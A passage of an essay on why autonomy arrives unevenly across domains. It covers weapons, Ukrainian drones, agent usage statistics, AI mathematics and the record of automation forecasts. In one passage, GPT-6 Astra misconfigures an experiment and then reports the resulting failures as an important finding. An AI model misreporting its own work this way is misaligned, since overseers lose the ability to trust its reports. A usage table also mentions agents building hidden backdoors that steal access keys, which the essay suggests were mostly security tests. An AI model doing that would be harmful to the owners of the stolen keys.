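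Systems that protect tanks against incoming rockets leave people even less time. The oldest in the dataset entered service in 1978, and some react in under a millisecond. These are land weapons, but they don't have to drive or recognise anything on the ground.

The ship-based version of one American gun system can fire at small boats as well as missiles. The land version uses similar technology in more cluttered surroundings, but its makers limited it to targets in the air. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders.

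Identification can fail even in an open sky. In 2003 the American Patriot system misidentified a British and an American jet as missiles, and its batteries shot them down, killing three airmen. People also misidentify aircraft. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's computer had correctly shown that it was climbing and sending a civilian signal.

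### Moving and identifying

An armed drone may fly through empty air while it searches for a vehicle among trees, buildings and civilian traffic, so moving is easy but identifying the target is hard. A forecaster who gave the air a single difficulty rating would miss this difference and expect autonomous attack to arrive soon after autonomous flight.

Loitering weapons, which circle an area until they find a target, show how much target identification matters. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four in service, all Israeli, that could find and attack targets without a person. Their fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences, whose radars can be detected by their transmissions. Against armoured vehicles, operators preferred a mode that lets a person supervise and call off the attack. The aircraft and the air are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from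 the target and what might be near it.

Target recognition software had the same weakness. It worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but its false detections rose sharply in clutter or bad weather. Only robotic sentry guns used it to detect people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian.

The table separates the two problems for some of the systems described so far, and adds the ground robots that supply Ukrainian troops.

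| System | Surroundings for movement | What it has to identify | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | Easy until it nears the ground | A clear place for the package | One person oversees many |
| Ship's air defence | Does not steer itself | A fast object against the sky | Supervises and can stop it |
| Loitering weapon against radars | Easy | A distinctive radio signal | None needed after launch |
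| Loitering weapon against vehicles | Easy | A vehicle in a cluttered scene | Supervises and can abort |
| Ground supply robot | Hard | Obstacles and mines | Usually steers by remote control |

The systems that needed the least human involvement had easy versions of both navigation and target identification, or had to solve only one of them. Software has since become much better at recognising objects, but misidentifying a target still does far more harm than missing a turn. It is also harder to check, because a drone that hits the wrong vehicle may destroy both itself and the evidence, whereas a lost drone fails to arrive.

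### Ukraine's drones in the air, on land and at sea

The war in Ukraine allows a comparison of autonomy in the air, on the ground and at sea within the same armies and under the same pressures. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that aerial drones led in autonomy. Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground, and the study listed ground, sea and undersea vehicles as a major challenge still ahead. Even in the air, AI handled only certain functions, and people still decided whether to attack. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

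Ground robots have since spread quickly, but mostly under remote control. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports, from Defence Ministry figures, that supply and evacuation missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, cites an estimate by the head of a robotics company that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most of the others described as autonomous follow preset paths or avoid simple obstacles.

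The terrain explains much of this. Aerial drones fly over the craters, mud and ruins that ground robots have to cross, and a ground robot that loses its video link may be stranded there. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes driving across a battlefield as at least as complex as driving a taxi through London. The computing power this requires would also make a cheap, expendable robot much more expensive.

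Ground robots have been useful even under remote control, because losing one doesn't kill anyone. Six were destroyed trying to reach a soldier trapped near Russian positions, and the seventh brought him back alive. In one brigade, about 19 out of 20 ground-robot tasks were supply or evacuation. Bidochko finds that the robots do best on known routes with few decisions to make, much like trucks in a mine.

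In November 2026, Mukhina reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that a ground robot had driven almost 20 km with nobody steering. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew, freed from steering, watched for mines and Russian drones. The drive doesn't meet the standard of unsupervised service. The robot also depends on advance mapping, as most autonomous ground systems did in 2017, and a map may be out of date after the next bombardment.

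Ukraine's sea drones fit the claim less well. They have been effective in the uncluttered Black Sea, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that they shot down two Russian fighter jets there in May 2025. Yet people still control them remotely, likely in part because sea drones are few and expensive compared with small aerial ones, so Ukraine can assign an operator to each. Low clutter also makes both autonomy and remote control easier.

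### Jamming and wartime need

Jamming harms remote control more than it harms autonomy, though it makes a battlefield more hostile to both. Ukrainian officers and manufacturers interviewed for a 2025 CSIS study estimated that drone strikes succeed 10–20% of the time when a pilot needs a constant link, and 70–80% of the time with autonomous navigation. These estimates are rough and come partly from companies that sell the software, but the gap is large.

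Suppose that with a clear signal, a pilot succeeds 80% of the time and the software 75%. An army would keep the pilot. If jamming cuts the pilot's rate to 15%, the army will switch to the software, even though the software has not improved and the environment has become harder. When autonomous software comes into use therefore depends partly on how well the alternative works, which a rating of the environment leaves out.

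Armies can also accept much higher failure rates than civil aviation can. A cheap drone that fails on one flight in four may still be worth launching, while an airliner's critical systems must meet a standard of one failure in a billion hours. Clutter matters less when the operator loses little from a failure, although a drone that goes astray may harm civilians.

Besides making drones autonomous, armies can counter jamming by controlling them through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits the drone's range and can snap. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to cable-controlled drones instead. In one video, a Russian machine-learning drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment.

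Saving labour is another motive for autonomy. A single drone strike typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). It found that target recognition and help with navigation had become routine in Ukraine, but that nobody had fielded a drone able to plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it without help. It describes Russia's V2U drone as the closest. Elsewhere it says Russia already fields "fully autonomous systems", so the line between partial and full autonomy is evidently unclear even to specialists.

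### Legal and moral objections

The main legal objection to autonomous weapons is that the laws of war require judgements software can't make. An attacker has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, spare anyone who surrenders, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the systems of 2017 could do almost none of this. The only exception they knew of was a retired South Korean sentry gun that could recognise raised arms as surrender.

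Defenders of these weapons reply that a commander can make the judgements in advance by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use them. This works well for a warship far from civilian traffic, but less well for a drone that circles over a town for hours, because a bus may arrive after the commander has decided.

A related objection is that nobody may be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. One reply is that the law can hold the commander who launched it responsible, as with a missile. But that seems unfair if the commander could not have predicted what the software would do. Better testing would give commanders a sounder basis for predicting it.

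Other critics think it wrong in principle for a machine to decide that a person should die. Supporters reply that people kill out of fear, anger and confusion, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, and that a machine that made fewer mistakes would save lives. This doesn't fully answer the objection, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

*Defining Autonomy* also argues that indefinite caution has a drawback, because Russia learns from every use of its systems while the United States deliberates. That is a good reason to experiment, as CSIS proposes doing on American training grounds, but it doesn't show that the weapons are ready for use around civilians. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS wants the policy to cover both the drones and the software that selects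 targets for many of them at once. Such software has only the identification problem, since it doesn't move.

These objections have affected which countries built autonomous weapons. Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, but cancelled them before they entered service. Boulanin and Verbruggen list controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason, alongside cost and technical problems. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Israel built its own and exported them to many countries.

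## The record of software agents

A software agent reads text or screens and acts by running programs, changing files and sending messages. It doesn't travel over ground, so craters and mud don't hold it back as they do a ground robot. Its work still depends on how well it can sense its environment, how cluttered that environment is, and how easily its results can be checked.

Sensing demands are low when the agent can read everything it needs. A coding agent receives source code, error messages and test results as text. An agent that works from a scanned form may misread it, and no agent can read a spoken agreement that nobody wrote down. Clutter is unclear or conflicting instructions, or material that an agent could mistake for what it needs, such as an outdated manual or a file with nearly the same name as the right one. Checks on the agent's work range from tests that take seconds to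 a client's opinion months later.

| Task | What the agent reads | Likely clutter | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Code and error messages | Old code, a vague bug report | Run the tests |
| Prove a theorem | A precise statement | Very little | A proof-checking program |
| Handle a complaint | Messages and account records | Conflicting versions of events | The customer's reaction |
| Plan a research project | Papers, data, colleagues' views | Many plausible but weak ideas | Results, months later |

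On these ratings, agents should do best at mathematics and programming and worst at planning research, with customer service in between.

### Which fields use agents

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how its customers use agents. The study covers 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action by a model, such as running a program, searching a database or sending an email.

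Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for at most a few percent.

Counting tool calls exaggerates software's lead, because a coding agent may edit and test the same files dozens of times in one job. If coding made up half of all calls, but each coding job took five times as many calls as other jobs, only one job in six would be coding. Anthropic acknowledges this bias but could not correct it because it had no reliable way to link separate calls into one job.

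The sample also comes from a single provider, and customers who choose Claude may do more programming than those who choose other models. Claude sorted the calls into fields, and for privacy reasons nobody could read the underlying data to check the results. Software probably does lead, but 50% is a poor estimate of its share of all agent work.

### How closely people watch agents

About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in this sample alone.

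The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic tested the classification, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. On the other hand, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Being "involved" can also mean much less than watching every action, so we can't tell from the study how much of this work meets the standard of unsupervised service.

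Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The table lists some of the groups that scored highest for risk or autonomy.

| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Move sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieve patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Install bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
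| Trade cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Send meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitor email and report urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Check that a computer system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups combined high risk with high autonomy. The clearest exception, building hidden backdoors that steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. But many of the riskiest groups were probably security tests, and the cryptocurrency trades may also have been simulated.

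The most autonomous uses in the table are mostly routine chores in which a mistake does little harm. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a wrong one only wastes a few minutes. A bug fix on a live website is easier to test than most office work, yet it scored much lower for autonomy than the reminder. This suggests stakes affect how much freedom people give an agent, even where checking is easy. The evidence is limited, because one model assigned both scores and the table shows extremes rather than typical cases.

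Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had stopped approving each step and instead watched for problems.

This change makes sense for long jobs. If a job takes 200 actions and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals alone take 33 minutes. In the API data, people were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex.

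The longest uninterrupted runs also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so users' growing trust probably contributed as well as the models' growing ability.

Anthropic points out that programmers can run, compare and review code before they release it. In law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so Anthropic suggests that trust could develop more slowly in those fields. It considers this an open question, which its data can't answer because nearly all the evidence about experienced users comes from programming.

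### Agent use since early 2026

Agents spread quickly in the following months, including among people who weren't programmers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed the use of Codex, a tool that OpenAI released in April 2025 mainly for software development. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once.

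Programming's lead over other office work may therefore be short. Within about a year of Codex's release, people outside its original audience had become its fastest-growing group of users, but they started from a small base and may not have caught up.

Within OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much. This is the pattern to expect if AI use grows faster where work is easier to check. But Johnston and colleagues measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, so their figures don't show how much of the output was useful.

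Programmers' use of coding agents also grew. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions through April 2026, Anthropic found that users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. The share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Sales per representative, the number of contracts processed and the amount of code had all risen. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents.

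With six agent hours for every human hour, nobody can watch every action in real time. Some of this work, including work outside programming, is therefore close to unsupervised service. But Anthropic is not a typical employer, because its staff know the models unusually well and the company profits if others copy how its staff use them.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has even less incidental detail than programming, and a computer can check a complete formal proof. AI has advanced very quickly there. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

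The largest single release came from OpenAI that October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes its 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Most of the results were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, which can be easier to check because they need only one case.

OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and got results on roughly 9% of them. That success rate would be useless for a self-driving taxi, and it is valuable in mathematics only if someone can find the successes. If the model had presented every attempt as a proof, mathematicians without an automatic check would have had to read about 4,000 papers to find the few hundred correct ones.

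That reading is slow. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians gathered at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to just ten problems. They gave passing grades to answers to seven of the problems.

A proof in Lean, the proof-checking language, needs far less human attention. One of OpenAI's papers proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 199 pages. The theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and relies on a standard definition from Lean's library. A mathematician only has to confirm that those lines express the intended theorem.

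Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. By the time Leech and colleagues wrote about the results, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Repairs are normal in advanced mathematics, and the flawed proofs did no harm beyond wasting readers' time. So low stakes, as well as easy checking, helped this use of AI arrive early.

People had also resolved some ambiguities in advance. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026), so a model that starts from his list doesn't have to guess what Erdős meant. Mine operators do similar preparation on a larger scale when they mark out roads for driverless trucks.

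Mathematics is stronger evidence about what AI can do than about where people use it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results. He expects some to have practical value once people understand the new ideas and apply them, but that could take years. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much human guidance the others needed.

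### Work without a clear test

The same generation of models did much worse at everyday research work. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over.

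Models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code ran, so it would have passed a simple test, but anyone who understood the purpose of the experiment would have spotted the mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

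Newer models scored higher in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard.

An agent that scores 82% can meet most of the requirements and still save little time, because somebody has to find its errors. If two of the ten important figures in a report are wrong, somebody has to check all ten.

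Dropping tasks that models have mastered biases the test toward showing that they fall short. Epoch removed one basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The removed task is evidence for the claim, because someone can see at a glance whether a basic chart is acceptable.

This comparison controls for more than most because the employer and the models were the same across the tasks, and Epoch could throw away any bad result. The tasks still differed in ways besides ease of checking, since planning a project takes more steps than drawing a chart and requires more knowledge of the organisation. The results therefore fit the claim, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from ease of checking.

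### More code, slightly more software

Even in programming, agents have automated some steps much faster than others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines; interactive agents, which work with a programmer; and autonomous agents, which do whole tasks alone.

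| Measure | Cumulative increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes, with autocomplete | 40% |
| Code changes, after interactive agents | 140% |
| Code changes, after autonomous agents | 180% |
| Projects, after all three | 50% |
| Releases, after all three | 30% |

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase. Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work has become the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and judge whether it is ready for customers.

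They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula with this elasticity is

Y = (aA⁻³ + (1 − a)H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is finished output, *A* is the work AI does, *H* is human work and *a* is the weight on AI's part. Suppose we treat code changes as *A*, hold human work constant, and choose *a* so that 180% more code produces 30% more releases. Unlimited code would then increase releases by only about 33%. This is a simplification, and the limit would rise if agents learned to do the human part. But it shows why even a huge improvement in the easily checked part of a job may do little for the whole.

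Reports of software flaws show a similar gap. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that databases of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of all known flaws.

Tests make it easy to check whether code runs, but not whether anyone wants the product. A forecaster should therefore rate the steps of a job separately, as with the flight and targeting of an armed drone.

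### Why programming came first

Ease of checking is only one explanation for programming's lead. Programmers might have got agents first because they build tools for themselves. They notice when a coding agent fails, know how to fix it and can try the new version the same day. Codex's rapid growth outside software development fits this explanation, since it suggests that other workers were willing to use agents once a suitable product existed. But familiarity with the tools can't explain why Epoch's staff, who also work with AI every day, managed to hand over basic charts but not research plans.

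Abundant training data may also help explain why software agents arrived early. Public websites contain enormous amounts of code, often with a record of every correction. But they also contain a great many essays, reports and research papers, and models that write fluent prose still plan research badly. Lean proofs are far scarcer than ordinary code, yet models now write long ones, partly because a model can learn from its own attempts when a program checks them. Scarce data is therefore less of an obstacle where checking is easy. The data for office work may lack a record of the steps people took, since a finished report doesn't show which ideas its writer tried and rejected.

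Programmers can also undo mistakes. Version control software keeps earlier copies of every file, so if an agent ruins a program on a developer's computer, the developer can usually restore it in a few minutes. This probably helps explain why users let coding agents act without asking first. It doesn't explain why agents are good at coding, because a bad research plan is just as easy to throw away.

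Money might matter more than any of these. Programmers are well paid, and AI companies want better coding agents to speed up their own research. There is much less commercial demand for mathematics, and Aaronson quotes the Association for Human Mathematics complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". AI companies still had reasons to do it, including prestige and the chance to test their models, so the comparison with mathematics weakens the commercial explanation but doesn't rule it out.

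The table compares the explanations across three kinds of work. The ratings are rough, and they come after the results.

| | Programming | Formal mathematics | Research planning at Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Workers know AI tools well | Yes | Some do | Yes |
| Plenty of examples to learn from | Yes | Fewer | Of finished work, not the steps |
| Easy to undo mistakes | Usually | Yes | Yes, before the work starts |
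| Strong commercial demand | Yes | Little | Some |
| AI results in late 2026 | Widespread use | Major open problems solved | Below the employee standard |

Ease of checking fits the results better than the other explanations do, but there are only three cases, and the last row mixes use with ability, which may have different causes. Easy checks seem to help models become good at a task, while low stakes and reversible mistakes seem to determine how far people let them work alone. Messiness could also explain much of the pattern, since research planning is messier than proving a stated theorem, and agents in METR's tests failed more often on messy tasks.

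A study of many occupations could separate these effects better. Researchers could ask workers how long it takes to tell whether each of their tasks has gone well, and how often two experts would agree on that judgement. They could then compare the answers with how well AI does each task and how much it is used, after allowing for wages, the harm from errors, the available data and the need for a licence. The workers should give their ratings without knowing how well AI does the tasks, so that hindsight doesn't influence them.

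Tasks on which the explanations disagree would be the most informative. A bank can check the amount and account number of a payment in milliseconds, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. A company can withdraw a weak advertising slogan within hours, but it may never learn whether a different one would have sold more. If agents become better at preparing payments than at writing slogans, but companies let them publish slogans unsupervised first, then ease of checking has more effect on what agents can do, and the stakes have more effect on what companies let them do unsupervised.

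## How earlier forecasts from domain structure turned out

For more than 20 years, economists and engineers have used the structure of tasks to forecast which ones machines would take over. Their old forecasts are a better test of whether task structure predicts automation than ratings made today, because the forecasters did not know the outcome. Most forecasters correctly judged what was hard for the machines of their time, but many wrongly assumed it would stay hard.

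### Written rules and left turns

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. It counted watching the temperature of a steel finishing line as routine, but not driving through city traffic, because drivers can't fully explain how they do it.

In their model, people and computers can both do routine tasks, but only people can do the rest. Total output is

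Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where *R* is routine labour, *C* is the work that computers do, *N* is nonroutine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. A routine worker can't earn more than a computer costs for the same work. If β is one half and the price of computing halves, routine wages halve too. Nonroutine wages double, because each nonroutine worker now has four times as much routine work to build on.

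American employment data fitted the model. Routine work shrank from the 1970s onwards, mainly in industries that were adopting computers quickly. The shift away from routine work had been small in the 1960s, before computers spread. The researchers estimated that the model explains about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

The claim would be circular if "routine" meant "already automated". Autor and colleagues reduced this risk by using job ratings that mostly predate the personal computer, taken from a government catalogue called the Dictionary of Occupational Titles.

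Levy and Murnane turned the account into a forecast in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much information that nobody was likely to find rules to replace the driver's judgement. The technology of the time supported their forecast. In March 2004, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a desert race for driverless cars, and the best vehicle covered about 7 of the 142 miles.

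In October 2010, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, some of them in city traffic, with a person ready to take over. The technical part of the forecast had held for six years. But driverless taxis did not open to the public until 2020, so anyone who used the book to rule out unsupervised service would have been right for 16 years. Google's engineers gave the car laser sensors and a detailed map, and later trained much of its software on recorded driving, rather than writing down everything a driver knows.

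Another of the 2003 examples was already out of date when it was published. Autor and colleagues listed reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as nonroutine, but by the late 1990s a neural network from Bell Labs was reading the amounts on an estimated 10% or more of American cheques, with doubtful ones passed to people. A footnote in their paper described neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Another footnote cites the economist Herbert Simon's observation that controlling a machine's surroundings, as driverless mines do, can replace flexibility in the machine itself.

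### A probability for every occupation

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University tried to allow for machine learning in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They assumed that with enough data, computers could do almost any task that did not involve three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers at a workshop to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They then described each occupation by nine ratings from an official database, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model on how the ratings related to the labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation,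 perhaps within a decade or two.

The model reproduced the labels well, which shows only that it had learned the labellers' opinions. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) asked roughly 300 AI and robotics researchers, as well as readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, to sort the same 70 occupations. The researchers classed fewer occupations as at risk than the readers did.

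Earlier forecasts interpreted the rating for finger dexterity in opposite ways, which shows how uncertain this kind of reasoning is. Autor and colleagues used it as a sign of routine manual work that machines would take over, while Frey and Osborne later used it as a sign of a bottleneck that would keep machines out. A job that requires nimble fingers can involve repeating one movement all day or handling a different object every time, and the rating doesn't distinguish the two.

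| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi driver | 89% | Driverless taxis in many cities |
| Heavy truck driver | 79% | Driverless trucks on a few routes |
| Mathematician | 5% | AI has solved major open problems |
| Software developer (applications) | 4% | Agents do whole coding tasks alone |
| Writer or author | 4% | Models write fluent prose, usually for a person to check |
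| Physician or surgeon | 0.4% | No unsupervised surgery |

The forecast order has held up better than the forecast probabilities. Taxis reached unsupervised service before trucks, and before software agents did much work alone. Autonomous surgery is still at the research stage. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University carried out a main part of gallbladder removal on eight sets of pig organs without a person steering it, but the organs were not in living animals. The forecasts were clearly wrong that the need for creative intelligence would protect mathematicians, programmers and writers about equally well, since machines are now capable in all three fields.

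Employment data are a weaker test. Georgieff and Milanez of the OECD compared employment growth across occupations in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using a later measure of automation risk built on the same bottlenecks. Employment grew by 18% in low-risk occupations and by 6% in high-risk ones. The difference is in the predicted direction, but even the high-risk occupations grew. The number of heavy truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.6 million in 2013 to about 2 million in 2023.

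None of this refutes Frey and Osborne, who estimated what would become technically possible and set no firm date. Employment can grow in an automated trade if lower prices attract enough customers, and it can shrink because of imports. An occupation also combines many tasks, which Autor and Price (2013) define in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* as units of work activity that produce output. Machines usually take over some of these tasks before others. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) accounted for differences between workers with the same job title, the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%.

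### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers are easier to score because they give a separate date for each task. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. The table gives the year by which the combined answers implied a 50% chance that AI could do each task.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
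|---|---|---|
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2027 | Only on certain routes, if at all |
| Write a best-seller | 2049 | No known case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | Not reached |
| Do publishable mathematical research | 2059 | Largely reached in 2026 |

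In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. The best student had scored 90. The last row includes "largely" because the survey's definition of research requires AI to also choose the theorems, and people had posed most of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

The forecast order can be scored by counting the pairs of tasks it put in the right order, as in the test by order of arrival. If driverless trucks don't yet count as having arrived, the order of 12 pairs is known, and the researchers got seven right, while random guessing would average six. If Aurora's first trips in 2025 do count, they got 11 of 14 right. Every error in either count comes from placing mathematics too late.

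Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The forecasts for mathematics were still too late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 the researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22 and solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in 27. Three years later, Anthropic's models helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, but electricians were still wiring houses.

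The researchers also named occupations they expected to be among the last that machines could fully take over. The most common category was "computer and mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Programming was the first field where AI agents spread widely.

The dates depend heavily on how the questions were worded. In 2023, the researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same. Each person was asked about only four of the 39 tasks, so the order comes from combining different people's answers. Few of them may have considered whether machines would do wiring or prove theorems first.

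Survey forecasts changed slowly until ChatGPT made AI's progress obvious. The forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in the first survey after ChatGPT's release. But the dates for the 32 individual tasks repeated from the earlier survey moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

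The Forecasting Research Institute began a regular panel of AI experts in 2025. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide about 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from well under 1% in late 2024. The public expected about 12%. It is too early to score these forecasts. The panel also gave AI about a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The early proof suggests that even this panel underestimated progress in mathematics, though one event can't refute a probability.

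### Forecasts that named the setting

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey about whether level 4 vehicles would be available by the end of 2019 and level 5 vehicles by the end of 2021. Forecasts about driverless cars in general can't test how surroundings affect when they become available, because a level 4 vehicle might work only on one private estate or all over San Francisco.

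The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reported that poor light, bad weather and foliage limited target-recognition software. Its committee expected the first such systems to point out possible targets to people, not to act alone. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the software had much the same trouble with clutter and bad weather, and people still made most decisions to attack.

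At a 2017 forum, Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University predicted that automated cars would first work in "well-constrained, geographically controlled environments", such as gated communities, and that cars able to drive anywhere would take at least ten years. The National Academy of Engineering's *Autonomy on Land and Sea and in the Air and Space* (2018) records his talk. He was right that services would start within boundaries, though these enclosed ordinary public streets. He also called long-haul trucking a logical candidate for automation, as many others did at the time.

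The most detailed forecast came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of events and the earliest year he thought each could happen.

| Event | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None in regular use |
| Driverless taxis between fixed stops in a major American city | 2022 | Companies largely skipped this stage |
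| City district closed to human drivers | 2027 | None planned |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities by autumn 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in part of a major American city | 2032 | San Francisco by 2024 |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 | None by mid-2026 |

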